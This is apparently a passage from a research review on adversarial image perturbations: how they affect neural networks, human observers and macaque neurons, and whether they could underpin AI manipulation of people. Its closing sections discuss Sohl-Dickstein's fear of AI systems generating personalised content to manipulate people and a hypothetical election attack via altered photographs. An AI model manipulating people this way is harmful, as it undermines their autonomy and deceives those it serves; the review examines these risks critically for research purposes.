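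The published paper offers two possible explanations. People who have time to look may be fundamentally more robust because the brain has top-down connections from later to earlier stages of vision, or lateral connections within a stage. In that case, similar connections might protect machines. Alternatively, people with time to look may be just as vulnerable, but attacks designed on feedforward networks do not transfer to a brain that has had time to use its feedback. According to the earlier version, if this second explanation is right, more brain-like models might produce adversarial examples that work on people even after long consideration.

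The experiment can't show that feedback made the difference, since it varied viewing time, not feedback. With more time, people can also think about what they see and move their eyes. Eye movements matter because the retinal layer assumed a gaze fixed on the centre of the image.

Other researchers took up the feedback idea. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* cites the 2018 result as a sign that slower, recurrent computation could help against attacks. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (2020) reports that feedback made networks more robust on small images and added to the benefit of adversarial training. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026), repeated refinement made an artificial network called RAFT more robust to white-box attacks, but the paper calls this mechanism only a "candidate". Feedback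 has not solved the problem. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at barely above 70%, compared with about 100% on unaltered images.

Tests suggest that people are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, but not because of feedback. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, designed perturbations on several versions of ResNet50, a feedforward network, and asked people to choose among nine animal classes. Perturbations from the normally trained version had almost no effect. With an adversarially trained version, about 90% of answers differed from the original class. In a targeted attack, people chose the intended class 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. The total change was equivalent to moving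 every colour value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255.

These images appeared for 200 milliseconds without a mask, and viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference. Feedback therefore had time to act but did not protect people. The attack also transferred to people even though the attacked network lacked feedback, and this transfer depended on how the network had been trained. Elsayed's team had foreseen a difficulty that applies here too. If most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, the original label may no longer be correct.

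Recordings from a monkey's brain also weaken the case for copying biology. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) modelled 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and used the model to design perturbations for each site. The sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. Their true sensitivity could be higher, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of the brain. But Guo and colleagues counted only the signals from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, so slower feedback could correct the errors. An animal's judgement also draws on many more neurons than any one site records.

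Elsayed wrote in slides that even hurried people are much more robust than computer vision models, but still called for research on systems that can cope with inaccurate components, for instance through backups or by combining several kinds of input. This approach doesn't require first knowing how people resist the attacks.

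## Later tests on people and the worry about manipulation

After 2018, researchers asked whether people and networks make the same mistakes more generally, and whether tiny perturbations still affect people who can look for as long as they like. Sohl-Dickstein coauthored the main follow-up and connected its results to his fear that AI will manipulate people.

### The dispute over nonsense images

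Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments. Five used "fooling images", patterns that look like nonsense to people but that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. In most of the experiments, participants guessed which label the network had given. When they chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they chose from 48 labels, about nine in ten participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Agreement was also above chance for altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner and computer-rendered objects with adversarial textures.

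Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that "nine in ten" was a share of participants, not of answers. Someone who guesses blindly among 48 labels for 48 images gets one match on average, so Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of the people with exactly one. By this measure, 45% of people guessing blindly would agree with the network. The actual participants matched it on about 10% of images, compared with 2% by chance, and none of the 335 matched it on half of them.

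Dujmović and colleagues then showed how much the result depends on the wrong answers offered. They gave people four labels for each of ten images. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the picture, barely above the 25% expected by chance. One picture, which the network labelled "volcano", contained a bright orange curve, and the competing labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was at chance for the team's own images, which looked like television static. When the wrong labels were plausible, agreement was no better than chance even for images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks.

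The team picked the competing labels by eye to make the test hard, so neither 28.5% nor 74% is a typical figure. Together, the two papers suggest that people often notice a superficial resemblance without recognising the object. Zhou and Firestone themselves allowed for this, pointing out that a cloud can resemble a dog without appearing to be one, but a network has to pick a label and can't make that distinction.

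Neither paper settled whether subtle perturbations affect people. A tiny perturbation to a famous photograph of a panda makes a network classify it as a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered photograph, even in a forced choice. Dujmović and colleagues accepted the 2018 effect but stressed that it was much smaller than the effect on networks.

### Smaller perturbations and no time limit

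Veerabadran and colleagues tested subtle perturbations directly. Their 2023 paper has eleven authors, including all seven from the 2018 paper on human vision. Its Experiment 1 reanalyzes data from the 2018 paper, so it is not a replication and doesn't count as further evidence. The data statement credits the experiment to the 2018 paper, and the numbers of participants are identical.

The team raised three doubts about that experiment. People who could answer only "cat" or "dog" might have seen just a poor picture of a cat, not anything resembling a dog. The perturbation, at ε = 32, was larger than researchers normally use against networks. It might also have hidden details that people need to tell the two animals apart. In the untimed cat and dog test, the 50 participants still made more errors on adversarial images than on control images, so obscured detail may have caused some of the original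 effect.

Experiments 2 to 4 avoid these problems by showing two versions of the same photograph side by side until the participant answers. The participant always chooses which version looks more like a named class, such as a cat. Both versions show the same object, so the object itself gives no reason to prefer either. The perturbation sizes are ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16.

| Experiment | People | Example of a pair | What the comparison achieves | Remaining weakness |
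|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 389 | A cat perturbed to look more like a cat to networks, and the same cat perturbed to look less like one | Asks a natural question | The perturbations might only sharpen or blur the cat |
| 3 | 396 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Matches the size and statistics of the perturbations | One version may look more distorted |
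| 4 | 389 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and the same omelette perturbed towards "truck" | Shows whether the answer depends on the question | The question makes little sense |

Participants worked online, viewing screens of different sizes from different distances, so the team designed the perturbations to keep working when the image was rotated, resized or shifted. The team attacked six networks at once and again blurred their input as the eye does. They found no reliable sign that the blur strengthened the effect much, although Elsayed and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that it was important.

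People chose the predicted version more often than chance in all three experiments and for every class tested, and the bias grew with the perturbation size, ε. Across the four sizes, the 95% confidence interval for the perceptual bias was 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 in Experiments 3 and 4.

Experiment 4 is the best evidence because people answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture can't explain that. For Experiment 3, the team confirmed that the adversarial versions looked more distorted, but a further control indicated that people were not choosing on that basis.

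At ε = 2 in Experiment 4, people made the predicted choice on 52% of trials. A network that the team had not used to design the images did so on 85.3%. One way to compare these figures is to suppose that the perturbation decides a share s of the answers and that the rest are coin tosses. The predicted choice then comes up with probability

s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2.

For people, s is 4%, or one answer in 25. For the network it is about 71%.

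This effect is too small to detect in any one person. Each participant completed 96 trials, not counting attention checks, spread over the four perturbation sizes. If the sizes were equally common, each participant completed 24 trials at ε = 2. Someone unaffected by the perturbation would make the predicted choice in 12 of them on average, and the participants did so in about 12.5. The team could detect the difference (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests) only because it tested nearly 400 people.

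Participants typically felt that their choices were arbitrary, according to Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*. A deliberate strategy is therefore unlikely to explain the results at ε = 2, where the two pictures look virtually identical. It is harder to rule out at ε = 16, where the changes are more obvious. Participants knew that the team would compare them with a machine, and at that level they might have tried to guess its answer. Yet even at ε = 16, people made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed, and they still saw an omelette as an omelette even though the perturbation made it seem slightly more like a cat.

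### Why people and networks agree

Experiment 5 compared two kinds of network as sources of perturbations. Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image, a design inspired by the visual cortex. Self-attention networks, first developed for language, divide the image into patches and relate every patch to every other. The team used each kind to perturb a photograph towards the same class, at ε = 16, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that class. They chose the self-attention version more often, by 10 to 13 percentage points.

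The advantage was less clear when the team repeated Experiment 4 with each kind of network separately. People made the predicted choice 52.5% of the time with self-attention networks and 51.5% with convolutional networks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistical regularities in natural images. A brain-like architecture can't be the main reason for the agreement, because self-attention networks are less brain-like but predicted people's choices at least as well. These networks' perturbations also followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer the version whose perturbation contained more edges.

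The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The correlation between edges and preference was only 0.16, and the team varied the networks rather than the image statistics that supposedly matter. Perturbations along edges may also just be easier to see.

### Stronger effects from adversarially trained networks

Networks can steer people further than the 52% figure suggests. In their 2023 experiment, Gaziv and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to perturb images, and people chose the intended animal class 60% of the time. The perturbations were about ten times as large as ε = 2 allows, but equally large ones from a normally trained network did not work, so size alone does not explain the result. With the adversarially trained network, people chose the intended class more than 10% of the time once the perturbation was equivalent to changing every colour value by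 about 6.

The method also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, where people chose the intended class 55% of the time. Gaziv and colleagues warned that such knowledge could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception without their consent.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment on macaques. The team aimed to change the activity of chosen sites in the inferior temporal cortex, using image changes that looked nearly imperceptible to the researchers. On the first day, the team recorded how about ten sites responded to thousands of photographs. Overnight, it fitted an adversarially trained network to those responses and used it to design perturbations for new photographs. On the second day, it showed the monkey the original and perturbed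 versions.

The perturbations typically shifted activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations, roughly two and a half times the size of the unintended changes. A site's normal range spans about four standard deviations. In one test, the team reproduced the MIT logo as a pattern of activity across six sites.

This is closer to an attack on a particular brain than anything in the human experiments, but it required electrodes implanted in that brain. It also needed a new perturbation for each image, because the model predicted that a single fixed pattern would have no overall effect. The perturbations worked less well than the model predicted, and the team left their effects on perception and behaviour to future research.

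Networks that can be used to influence people's perception may still be poor models of it. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that each led two of four robust classifiers to give confident but different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each classifier matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

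Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always disagree, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and their average match rate has to be 50%. But a classifier that categorised pictures as people do would have matched the human answer nearly every time, and none of the four came close. Seventeen other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure of ordinary agreement. They matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

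Reznik and colleagues reconcile their findings with the earlier ones by pointing out that adversarial training constrains a classifier only on images very close to natural ones. The 2023 experiment made small changes to real photographs, whereas the generated pictures could be very different from any photograph. A network that predicts well which small changes sway people can therefore still predict poorly how they will categorise something unfamiliar.

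### From a small bias to manipulation

In a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published on 9 December 2023, Sohl-Dickstein described targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest fears about AI in the medium term, and he put it first in the list of top fears in an essay from the same year. He writes in the essay that a primitive social media algorithm that only selects existing posts can already keep him scrolling for hours. Future systems could use a person's online history to generate text, sound and video tailored to them, in order to sell a product, promote a political agenda or cause addiction. In the same essay, he presents his "hot mess" view of misalignment, that AIs will become less coherent as they become smarter, as a separate argument.

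In the talk, he used adversarial examples as a "motivating example" for his fear of manipulation. He showed the audience two pictures perturbed at ε = 2 and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the predicted picture, which would be a split of 60 to 40. That effect is far larger than the experiments found, but he used only one pair of pictures, and the people who voted second had seen the first group's hands. He said the measured bias was 2% to 3% and concluded that people should worry more about "manipulative superstimuli".

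The experiments support part of this reasoning by showing that an algorithm with no access to anyone's brain or responses can find image changes that shift people's responses in a chosen direction, apparently without their noticing. They provide much less support for the idea that such changes could control behaviour.

The participants chose between two nearly identical pictures with almost no other information to guide them. Someone choosing a drink or a candidate also has habits, opinions and other information, any of which could outweigh a faint visual signal. Saying that one omelette looks more like a cat is also very different from wanting, believing or doing something. The perturbations were not tailored to individual participants, so the experiments did not test personalisation, which is central to Sohl-Dickstein's fear.

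However, the measured bias probably understates what a determined manipulator could achieve. The team designed its perturbations to fool image classifiers, and Gaziv's results suggest that a better substitute for human vision produces much larger effects. A company that records how millions of people respond could optimise for their responses directly. It would also have no reason to keep its changes invisible, because a video can be openly compelling. Sohl-Dickstein's fear therefore does not depend on these experiments. His example of endless scrolling is closer to the danger he describes, although it is only an anecdote.

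In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might try to affect an election by altering a photograph of a politician to make the person look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. This danger has remained hypothetical. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues, who had not tested any practical consequences, wrote that an attack might make such a photograph look more like a cat or a dog, but that its effect on perceived trustworthiness was still an open question.

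They replied to the objection that the effect is weak by arguing that it could still be reliable across a population, and that automation would allow images to be altered on a very large scale. But a reliable effect can still be small. Suppose that in an election with a million voters, 50,000 choose between two candidates at random. If an altered photograph moved this group from 50% to 52% for one candidate, as the perturbation did at ε = 2, then 1,000 people would change their vote and the margin would shift by 2,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. That would matter only in a very close election, and the calculation assumes that a bias about which picture looks more like a cat carries over fully to voting.

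Sohl-Dickstein's essay proposes research that would address the missing step more directly. He suggests measuring how a system's ability to influence a person grows with the size of the model, the computing power used to train it and the amount of data about that person. He also proposes tools to detect material that has unusual effects on behaviour, and a filter that would rewrite text or images to remove manipulative subtext while keeping their information.
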